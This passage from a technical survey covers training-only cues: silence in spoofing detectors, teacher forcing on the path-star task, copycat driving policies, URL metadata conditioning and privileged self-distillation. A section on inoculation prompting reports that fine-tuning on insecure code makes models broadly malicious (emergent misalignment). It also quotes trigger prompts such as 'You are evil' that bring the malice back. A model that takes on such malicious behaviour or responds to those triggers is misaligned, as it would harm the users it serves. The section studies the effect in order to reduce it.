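On ASVspoof, trimming silence from the test clips raised the first classifier's error rate by about 6 points. Training on trimmed clips recovered less than 2 of those, so here too most of the increase came from losing the information in the silence. Across all the layers, the increase ranged from 6.3 points at layer 4 to 19.9 points. If recordings are trimmed before they reach a detector trained on the original ASVspoof clips, silence becomes a training-only cue, and the detector would do worse than its published score.

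Silence explains little of the much higher error rate on In-the-Wild. For classifiers trained on original clips, trimming the test clips changed the error rate by at most 1.11 points at any layer. Trimming both the training and test clips lowered layer 4's rate from 18.26% to 15.08%, but with only 54 speakers in each class, that difference could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer at some other layers. The detectors evidently had other weaknesses on unfamiliar recordings that removing this shortcut didn't fix.

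Elabid and Arar also looked at padding in speech models. The first layer of WavLM Base rescales its values using their mean and variance over the whole clip, including any zeros added as padding. The attention mask can't prevent this because it works only in the later transformer layers. For 500 randomly chosen training clips, padding to four seconds changed the output of layer 4 by an average of 31% of its usual size without an attention mask and 15% with one.

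Padding made little difference to detection. On the original ASVspoof clips, the layer-4 classifier had an error rate of 1.23% with padding and 1.48% without it. The amount of padding was also a weak cue, as a classifier that used nothing else had error rates between 41.6% and 48.9%. Elabid and Arar nevertheless recommend extracting WavLM Base features without padding, so that the output for a clip doesn't depend on the other clips in its batch.

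## Ground-truth answer tokens shown during training

Teacher forcing reveals the true answer tokens during training, which can cause a left-to-right model to fail when the start of the answer depends on what comes later. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle, the path-star task, in which models fail for this reason.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node and several arms of equal length. All nodes carry random numbers, and every edge points away from the start. This one has three arms:

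- 7 → 31 → 12 → 58 → 4
- 7 → 90 → 25 → 66 → 83
- 7 → 16 → 49 → 2 → 71

The prompt lists the twelve edges in random order (66→83, 7→31, 49→2 and so on), then the start node (7) and a goal at the end of one arm (83). The model must write the whole path, which is 7, 90, 25, 66, 83.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. Only one edge ends at 83, and it comes from 66. The only edge into 66 comes from 25, and the only edge into 25 comes from 90, which is next to the start. The path must therefore begin 7, 90. But the model writes from left to right, so it has to finish this search before it writes 90.

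Teacher forcing offers an easier way to predict every other node:

| Node to predict | Answer nodes the model can see | Rule that works in training |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | Search back from the goal |
| 25 | 7, 90 | Find the edge that leaves 90 |
| 66 | 7, 90, 25 | Find the edge that leaves 25 |
| 83 | 7, 90, 25, 66 | Find the edge that leaves 66, or copy the goal |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the edge lookup the Clever Hans cheat. Without it, predicting the later nodes would help the model learn to search backwards from the goal, since 66 is one step back and 25 is two. Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on these nodes is close to zero, so it learns almost nothing more from them. Only the first choice still requires the search. A model that guesses equally among 31, 90 and 16 has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on that node.

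The search is hard to learn from that single target because one wrong step leads to an unrelated node, so a nearly correct search has no lower loss than a random one. Suppose the model builds its search from simple operations, such as finding a node in the edge list and copying the token a certain number of places before it. With ten candidate operations per step, there are 1,000 possible three-step searches. A path of 20 nodes needs 18 steps, which gives 10¹⁸ possible searches. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that the time needed to learn the search therefore grows exponentially with its number of steps. They make an exception for a model inclined to repeat the same operation at every step, because it has only ten searches to try.

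### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and the state-space model Mamba on 200,000 graphs of each shape, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. Every column except the last shows the share of completely correct paths. The last column comes from a model that learned to predict only the first node after the start.

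| Arms | Nodes per path | Chance | Ordinary training | Reversed answers | No revealed tokens | First node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% | 4.5% |

After ordinary training, the model in effect picked an arm at random. To check that it was using the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the first node with a random neighbour of the start. All three models then followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, except on graphs with 20 arms, which they struggled to fit even in training. When the small transformer received the correct first node, it stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes. Its errors did not build up along the path the way they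 would under exposure bias.

In the reversed version, the model writes 83, 66, 25, 90, 7. Each node, including the first choice, now follows from the one before it by a single lookup. Teacher forcing reveals as many tokens as before, but this does no harm because the model can produce them all correctly at inference.

Teacherless training removes the revealed tokens by replacing the whole answer in the model's input with copies of one dummy token, so the model has to predict every node from the prompt alone. At inference it sees the same dummy tokens. GPT-2 Large learned several of the graphs this way, and its predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that it was working backwards. The zeros in the table are cases where it could not fit even the training data. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, and Mamba succeeded on none. Hiding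 the answer restores the training signal from the later nodes, but it also makes all of them harder to learn.

The last column helps explain how the lookup harms training. A model that never saw the later nodes, and so never learned the lookup, also stayed at chance. The main harm therefore seems to come from losing the training signal from the later nodes, rather than from the lookup leading the model to a bad solution from which training could not recover.

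Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder effect in three-digit addition. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, though more than training on sums written backwards.

### Easier examples as a remedy

The path-star task is unusually hard to learn, but small changes can make it learnable. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with small left-to-right transformers trained from scratch on two million graphs with two to five arms. None of the 11 runs on any graph size succeeded. When the edges of each arm stayed in order and the question came before the graph, every run succeeded. This version is much easier because the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

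Frydenlund also proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution for shuffled edges, so the difficulty is in learning it. Part of the difficulty was overfitting. The graphs were random, so the models almost never saw the same graph with two different goals and could memorise accidental links between a goal and other nodes. Frydenlund therefore added a second copy of each graph with another goal. The left-to-right models still failed, but a model with bidirectional attention, trained to fill in randomly masked answer nodes, then succeeded in every run with two, three or five arms and in 91% of runs with four. A few encoder-decoder models, which read the prompt in both directions but write from left to right, succeeded under ordinary teacher forcing.

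Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got left-to-right models to learn small graphs with shuffled edges in several ways. One method masked some of the earlier answer nodes or replaced them with random ones, which makes the edge lookup unreliable. Another left the lookup intact but sometimes named a node partway along the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one. In the example graph, finding node 90 takes three steps back from 83, but only two from 66 and one from 25. The model can learn the one-step search and then extend it. Training on paths of different lengths helped for the same reason.

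Frydenlund concludes that models need examples that break the search into smaller parts, and that blocking the lookup is only one way to provide them. This fits the original results well, because teacherless training also turns the later nodes into shorter versions of the search, and the models learned those nodes first.

The two sides disagree more about what the task shows about language models in general. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects harder problems that require planning, such as writing stories. Frydenlund doubts it, partly because choosing an arm may not be the difficult step. In one experiment, models first had to write a list that matched the first node of each arm with its last. They could find and sort both sets of nodes but usually could not match them, even though matching only required following each arm from one end to the other. The models learned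 the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

Frydenlund's argument against a general failure is also incomplete, because none of the remedies kept working as the graphs grew. But it shows that the lookup prevents a model from learning the skill only when the training data offer no easier way to learn it. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, unlike a training set of path-star graphs that all have the same shape.

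### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction keeps the revealed answer but asks for more at each position. The model has $k$ output heads, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead. If $q_m$ is the probability that head $m$ gives to the correct token, the loss at one position is

$$-\frac{\ln q_1 + \ln q_2 + \dots + \ln q_k}{k},$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all positions.

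With $k=1$ this is ordinary training. With $k=2$, a model that has seen only the start node, 7, must predict both 90 and 25. It can't look up the edge that leaves 90, because it hasn't seen 90 yet. Predicting 25 therefore trains it to search two steps back from the goal.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. Models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. They used the extra prediction heads only in training, and the finished models wrote one token at a time as usual.

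Huang and colleagues also prove how the extra head helps a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The second token to predict on these paths is the goal, so the extra head directly trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node before the goal. In ordinary training, the two layers must learn their parts together from a single target.

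To find out whether the benefit came only from disabling the lookup, they replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every node. Knowing the previous node then still leaves two options. Ordinary training did improve with more data and larger models on this task, but multi-token prediction remained ahead in most settings. It also helped on two other kinds of puzzle:

| Task | Ordinary training | Predicting 2 tokens | Predicting 7 tokens |
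|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a formula | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

The lookup therefore accounts for part of the difficulty of planning tasks, and the gain from looking ahead varies greatly between them.

*Looking beyond the next token* proposes Trelawney, a method that changes the training data and leaves the model and loss almost unchanged. It copies a later part of the training text to an earlier point, between two special markers. A training answer might read 7, [25, 66], 90, 25, 66, 83, where the brackets stand for the markers. To write 25 straight after 7, the model has to search back from the goal, and it can then find 90 as the node that leads to 25. The method leaves 90 out of the inserted part because revealing it would let the model use the forward lookup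 again. Part of the training data stays unaltered, so the model also learns to answer normally.

With five nodes per path and 2, 5 or 20 arms, Trelawney models solved every graph in the test, even without writing an inserted piece first, while ordinary models scored 50%, 20% and 5%. On ten-node paths with two arms, Trelawney models stayed near 50% when they answered directly, apparently because they could do the longer search only by writing part of it down. When the program added the opening marker and let the model write its own intermediate nodes, accuracy reached 91% if the inserted pieces had varied in length and position during training, but only 57% if they had come from a fixed position.

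Two related methods also hide part of the path from the model. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained with random masks, much like masked diffusion models, reliably solve the star-graph task. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues have the model make several internal predictions of coming tokens before it chooses the next one. This method beat ordinary training on mazes, Sudoku and a set of logic questions.

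### Learning the first choice alone

The original experiments used models that are small by current standards. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested whether scale solves the problem. They trained models to predict only the first node after the start, so the models could not learn the lookup or get any training signal from later nodes. Each model trained on paths of a single length.

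| Model | Longest path learned, in nodes after the start |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 7 |

The measure is lenient because it counts a length as learned if the model does detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms. Xu and colleagues present the small transformer's success as contradicting the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. But the small transformer also failed on paths with four nodes after the start, which were the shortest paths in the earlier study.

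The models could carry out longer searches than they could discover through training. Models trained on paths of five nodes could handle paths of up to eight, but those trained on six, seven or eight nodes never rose above chance. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search step by step, the models solved paths that needed 20 steps after only 20 training updates. The limits in the table apply only when the model has to answer at once, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning for this test. Writing out its reasoning before answering gives a model a way around the problem, as reversing the answers did in the original experiment.

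In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found a setting where models learn the first choice easily. They used one huge path-star graph throughout and never listed its edges in the prompt. The model learned the edges from separate training examples, each of which gave one node and asked for a neighbour. It also trained on the paths to three quarters of the arm ends and was tested on the rest. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, it predicted the first node of an unfamiliar path with up to 100% accuracy, even when it had been trained to predict only the first node of each training path.

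They explain this by how the model stores the graph. Each node has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and nodes on the same arm ended up with similar embeddings. The model can therefore choose the first node by finding the start's neighbour whose embedding is closest to the goal's, which replaces a search of up to ten steps with one comparison. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, which prevented this arrangement, the models failed.

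This doesn't help a model in the original task, where each graph is new and appears only in the prompt, but it does limit the general argument. Failing to learn from the later nodes is harmless if the model can learn a representation that makes the first choice easy.

### Planning in ordinary text

To illustrate their conjecture about stories, Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a plot in which a friend turns traitor and later proves to be a double agent. A writer must plan the reveal before writing the betrayal. A model trained with teacher forcing can predict the reveal from the earlier events it is shown, so it may never learn to set one up. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

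The choice between "a" and "an" is a much smaller version of the problem, because it depends on the next word, which the model has not yet written. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a", the more common article. Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

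Hanna and Ameisen then looked for internal features that represented the coming noun. Switching these features off made the models worse at predicting "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many errors, including in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The mid-sized models had some of the features needed to plan the noun but used them too weakly. In a related test, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

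Planning over a whole line seems to be rarer. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", chose "rabbit" as the rhyme and wrote the next line to fit. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the planned rhyme affected the words before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal states of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at the end of the first line, but changing this information affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models referred back to the first line's rhyme word when they had to produce the rhyme.

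These results rule out the strongest version of the conjecture, since some language models plan ahead in ordinary text. They are weaker evidence on whether revealed tokens reduce planning, because none of these studies compared models trained with and without the revealed tokens. A model may also skip planning a rhyme because it can usually find one when it reaches the end of the line.

### Policies that copy their own last action

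Robots and self-driving cars can learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of an expert. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from what the expert could observe. If the input includes recent history, it may reveal the expert's previous action, which is often the best single clue to the next one. Once the policy is in control, the previous action is the policy's own rather than the expert's.

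Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and shows an expert driver waiting 20 seconds at a red light and then driving for 20 seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous choice between "wait" and "drive" matches the expert on 398 of the 399 frames that have a predecessor, or 99.7%. It is wrong only when the light turns green. On the road, the car would never leave the light, because the policy would keep repeating its own "wait". Testing on new recordings would not expose the fault, since they also contain the expert's previous action.

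de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this kind of error causal misidentification and found it in standard control tasks and realistic driving. Giving the policy more information could make it perform worse, because the extra inputs included effects of the expert's decisions that the policy mistook for causes. Their remedy considers policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then lets them act or asks the expert for advice to find the right subset. The number of subsets doubles with every input, so ten inputs give 1,024.

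In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen and colleagues focused on the previous action as the cue and named the resulting failure the copycat problem. Because they knew in advance which cue to remove, they could use a simpler method that needs only the recordings. They also worked with more realistic tasks, in which the policy needs some history because a single observation doesn't show everything. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) explicitly treats the problem as shortcut learning that occurs when scenes and actions change smoothly.

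Copycat policies closely resemble path-star models in that the true recent past makes most training targets easy and leaves little training signal for the important decision. But a path-star model makes its mistake before it has written anything, whereas a copycat policy goes wrong through feedback from its own actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that one earlier study rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the failure to the change in inputs that this feedback causes. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a policy that ignored its previous action would not get stuck in this way.

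Recent robot and driving policies still have the problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes it in driving software and lists remedies that hide the car's past motion in some training examples or penalise the policy for encoding past actions. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies avoid it by using only the current observation, which leaves them without memory. Its method gives the policy a few meaningful moments from the past instead of the full history. It adds that long histories contain misleading patterns besides past actions.

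*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a version from November 2026 that more data cannot fix. A base policy proposes an action $b$, a human operator supplies a better one, $u$, and a small network called a residual head learns the correction, $u-b$. The head receives $b$ as an input, so it can reproduce the $-b$ part of its target exactly by copying. If the rest of its output is $g$, the robot's final action is

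$$b + (g - b) = g.$$

The base policy's proposal $b$ cancels out, so the head has to produce the whole action. Unlike the expert's previous action, $b$ is still present and correct when the robot is in use, so it is not a training-only cue. The copying comes from a flaw in how the training target is built, and it would remain even with unlimited demonstrations.

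## Hints and labels supplied on purpose during training

Teacher forcing reveals answer tokens as a side effect of efficient training. Developers also add cues on purpose, knowing that the model won't have them after training, because a label on its data or a hint about the solution may help it learn faster. This can work if the model learns to do without the cue or to infer the missing information itself.

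### Source labels in pretraining

Language models pretrain on text from very different websites. The same name may appear in a biography and in a joke, and the source helps to tell the two apart. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts each document's web domain before its text, so a Wikipedia article begins with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss is computed only on the document's text. The method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), uses these labels for the first 90% of training and drops them for the last 10%, the cooldown.

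The models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. They were tested without URLs on ten benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No URLs | 55.7% |
| URLs throughout | 50.3% |
| 90% with URLs and 10% without, mixed together | 56.4% |
| MeCo | 56.7% |

A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo. The gain was smaller for models of other sizes, at 0.2 points with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points with 3 billion or 8 billion.

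The model that always had URLs in training did badly without them, but two of the ten benchmarks account for about three quarters of its deficit. On one of them, a test of common sense, it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for the standard model. This seems to be the milder kind of harm, in which the model has learned the content but depends on the cue to use it. MeCo's cooldown lasts only 16 billion tokens, and a new model trained on that amount averages 48.7%, so most of MeCo's final ability must come from the labelled phase. Extending the cooldown to 30% of training lowered MeCo's average to 56.2%.

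The labels don't need to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the benefit seems to come from showing which documents belong together. The trained MeCo model could also still use URLs. Invented addresses that suited the test, such as factquizmaster.com for general knowledge, raised its average to 57.2% but barely affected the standard model.

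Developers have since used such labels to train larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training text.

### Labels that replace an inference

A label can also give a model information that it needs to learn to infer from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial text. Their program builds each text in five stages and chooses between two sets of grammar rules at each stage, which gives 32 possible grammars. Five tokens in front of the text can reveal these choices. In half of the training texts, the tokens revealed the first choice, the first three or all five, and mask tokens filled the remaining places. In the other half, and at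 inference, all five places held mask tokens.

The models then had to complete texts from their first few tokens. The table shows the share of grammatical results.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First one | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
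| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $j$ the label, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\,p(j \mid x).$$

Labelled text trains the model on $p(y \mid x, j)$, how to continue a text when the grammar is known, but gives it no practice at $p(j \mid x)$, inferring the grammar from the text. A long prompt makes that inference easy, so the model can use what it learned from labelled text. The lack of practice hurts more when the prompt is short. Visible padding similarly separates learning an answer's wording from learning its length.

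Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states support this account. After five tokens, they identified the grammar at about chance level in models trained with three or five labels, but did better in the model trained without labels. The gap had largely disappeared after 50 or 100 tokens.

But the drop to 0% probably exaggerates the damage. Without labels, all four models had almost the same next-token loss at every position the researchers checked, so their predictions can't have differed much on average. If the program always chose the most probable token, a small change in probabilities could have turned every completion from right to wrong. The results for one-token prompts fit this explanation. Three models scored 0%, and the fourth averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, as would happen if one run in five were entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

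Prompt length also matters with real text, though the effect is smaller. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the URL model, they put URLs in front of 90% of the text. With five solved examples in the prompt, the URL model averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks and the standard model 46.7%. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Short prompts therefore removed the benefit of URLs without making the URL model worse than the standard one. Their own run of MeCo scored no better than the standard model, possibly because they used different data and test software.

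In the follow-up *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), classifiers could identify a document's topic more accurately from models trained with metadata than from a standard model, even when the label was empty. This seems to contradict the artificial-text result, but the classifiers used the model's state after up to 100 tokens, by which point the gap in the artificial texts had largely closed.

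The same study tried placing the label after the document. Causal attention then prevents the model from using the label to predict the text, and the model has to predict the label from the text instead, which trains $p(j \mid x)$ directly. With detailed topic labels, this raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%, the same gain as placing them before the document.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model that both receives labels describing the next stretch of text and learns to predict them. At inference, the model uses its own predicted labels unless a user sets them. Users can therefore still control the output through the labels, but when they don't, the model relies on its own guesses instead of the true labels it was given in training.

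Labels that users can supply do not need to be removed. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their URL, country and continent. Such labels help with questions whose answer depends on the country, such as when the school year starts. The models predicted regional news best when they had labels both in training and at inference. With labels at only one stage, they did better than with none, but not as well as with labels at both.

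### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation trains a language model on its own answers, with a copy of the same model as the teacher. The teacher sees privileged information, such as a worked solution, that the student doesn't. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method, which in its original form works as follows:

1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
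2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem and its solution $s$. It writes nothing, but assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the student gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's, the basic loss at that position is

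$$\sum_v q_t(v)\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

The solution affects only the target $q_t$ and never enters the student's input, so nothing is missing from that input at inference. The student learns to write like a model that has seen the solution. This differs from a training-only cue in the main sense, which the model learns to read.

Training a student to match a teacher that has seen the solution can make the student worse. Suppose half of all problems need method A and half need method B, and the student can't tell them apart at first sight. It picks each method 30% of the time and checks first the other 40%, which always leads to the right method, so it succeeds 70% of the time. Because the teacher has seen the solution, it picks the right method 98% of the time and checks only 2% of the time. The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's average across problems, which is 49%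 for A, 49% for B and 2% for checking. The student then succeeds only 51% of the time, because it rarely checks but still can't tell which method a problem needs.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, observed a decline of this kind. They trained three Qwen3 models with the basic loss and tested them on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The smallest model's answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 43.3% to 30.0%. The larger models declined similarly.

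Robert and Qader describe two other studies that found harm. Kaur and colleagues measured relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering, although the same hints helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, because it had lost some of its rarer correct approaches.

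### Which hints are safe

Robert and Qader use a criterion from robotics, under which a hint is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input. In one driving project, the teacher saw the exact layout of the scene and the student had only a camera, but imitation worked because the camera image showed the layout. In the example with two methods, a student that could recognise which method a problem needs could fully match the teacher.

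By this criterion, a plan or a general hint should be safer than a final answer, because the student can't reconstruct the answer without solving the problem. Robert and Qader rank hints in this order but warn that the evidence only partly supports the ranking. In one study they cite, the teacher was given a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This beat giving the teacher the full solution by 5.3 points. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities even where the student was right, while the critique concentrated the training on the mistakes.

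In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of hint on three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using each model's best checkpoint for each competition.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
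| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General framing of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The results support the criterion only weakly. Hints that a student could plausibly infer from the problem did best in the two larger models, but beat the full solution by less than two points. In the smallest model, the full solution did best. The final answer, which should be the riskiest hint, did about as well as the full solution in the larger models. Choosing the best checkpoints also inflates all the trained scores. One difficulty is that the criterion depends on the student as well as the hint, because a stronger student can reconstruct more.

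### Does the hint teach anything?

Training with each hint in that comparison improved on the untrained model, but the hints may not have caused the improvement. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out long reasoning first, which their developers call thinking mode. Tian and colleagues followed the original method, in which the teacher assigns its probabilities in thinking mode while the student answers directly. The student can therefore learn from the teacher even if both see only the problem.

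Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, compared students whose teacher saw a hint with students whose teacher did not. They used Qwen3-1.7B and tested it in thinking mode on 384 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points without a hint, 1.7 when the teacher saw the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with the right answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no hint was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hints tested. In SmolLM3-3B, a full reasoning trace added a clearer 2.0 points halfway through training, but all the SmolLM3-3B students later fell below the original model.

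The students' own answers mattered more than the choice of hint. When Zhang and colleagues had the students write long reasoning during training, the same hints came with declines instead of gains in both models. This changed both the length of the answers and how much of each answer counted in the loss, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

They also tested whether students do worse because the teacher discourages words such as "wait" and "check". The teacher made these words less likely in both kinds of training, including the one that improved accuracy. Reducing the loss on these words barely changed how often the students used them. The lack of checking in the example above is therefore not enough to explain the harm.

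He et al. go further and argue that the hint mainly controls how long the model reasons. Their evidence starts with the original method's cap on each token's contribution to the loss. Suppose the student gives "so" and "wait" a probability of 50% each, and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. The contribution of "so" is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.11. If this exceeds the cap, it becomes a constant and has no influence on training. The term for "wait" remains, and it falls as the student's probability of "wait" rises. Training therefore favours "wait", even though the teacher gives it a lower probability than "so".

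With an extremely low cap, the students did move away from the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. He and colleagues then reversed the training outright by using a target proportional to

$$p_t(v)\left(\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right)^n,$$

which favours tokens that the student prefers more than the teacher does. With $n = 0.1$, the three models peaked at 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3%, up from about 14%, 23% and 26%. In a version where the teacher saw a solution to an unrelated problem, they still reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. With $n = 1$, the answers kept growing until they hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero.

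These gains probably come from abilities the models already had. They can't come from the content of the solution, since an unrelated one worked nearly as well. He et al. kept thinking mode off throughout, and their best 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.8%. Tian et al. measured 75.3% on the same competition for the untrained model, apparently with thinking mode on.

The evidence for a switch is strong for these models but narrow, since it comes from 30 problems, one model family and one training run per setting. Hints may still teach something in other settings, as the SmolLM3 results suggest. The capped losses in the other two studies may have pushed students away from the teacher at some positions too, which makes it harder to attribute the students' gains to the hints.

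### Inoculation prompting

Removing a cue after training can also be useful if the model has learned something unwanted along with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment in fine-tuning models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, a side effect called emergent misalignment. The system prompt during training included the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant." At inference, the models rarely showed this wider malice when given either no system prompt or one with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

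The instruction works like the stronger cue in gradient starvation. Suppose the model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 5% without the instruction and 60% with it. Training raises the line's score in proportion to the remaining error, which is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.40 with it, so training changes the model less when the instruction is present. Those changes also happen on inputs that contain the instruction, so the model can learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction. Much of the behaviour then disappears when the instruction is removed at inference.

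MeCo relies on its final phase to transfer what the model learned with labels to unlabelled text. Inoculation must omit such a phase, because training on the same insecure code without the instruction would teach the unwanted behaviour as a default. The instruction must also account for the unwanted trait but not the skill developers want to keep, because removing the instruction could otherwise weaken both.

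The trait remains in the model, and prompts can bring it back. The prompt "You are evil" readily restored the malicious behaviour, and "You write insecure code" restored it to some degree. Even "You write secure code" brought out some of it, so a developer could trigger the trait with a reasonable instruction.

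## How to detect reliance on a training-only cue

Developers usually judge a model by its loss on held-out examples, but these normally contain the same cues as the training data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake-news and sarcasm detectors.

A faulty model can even have a lower held-out loss than a sound one. *Future leakage in block-quantized attention*, by the chip company MatX, compares two language models with 1 billion parameters, one of which had a fault that let information about upcoming tokens reach earlier predictions. MatX measured both models' loss on the same held-out text in two ways.

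| Model | Whole text in one pass, as in training | One token at a time, as in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2.56 | 2.66 |
| Corrected | 2.64 | 2.64 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the faulty model.

### Comparing training with generation

MatX compared two losses on the same text with the same earlier tokens, changing only whether the later tokens were present during the computation. The corrected model shows no gap between the two losses, so the faulty model's gap of 0.10 must come from the later tokens.

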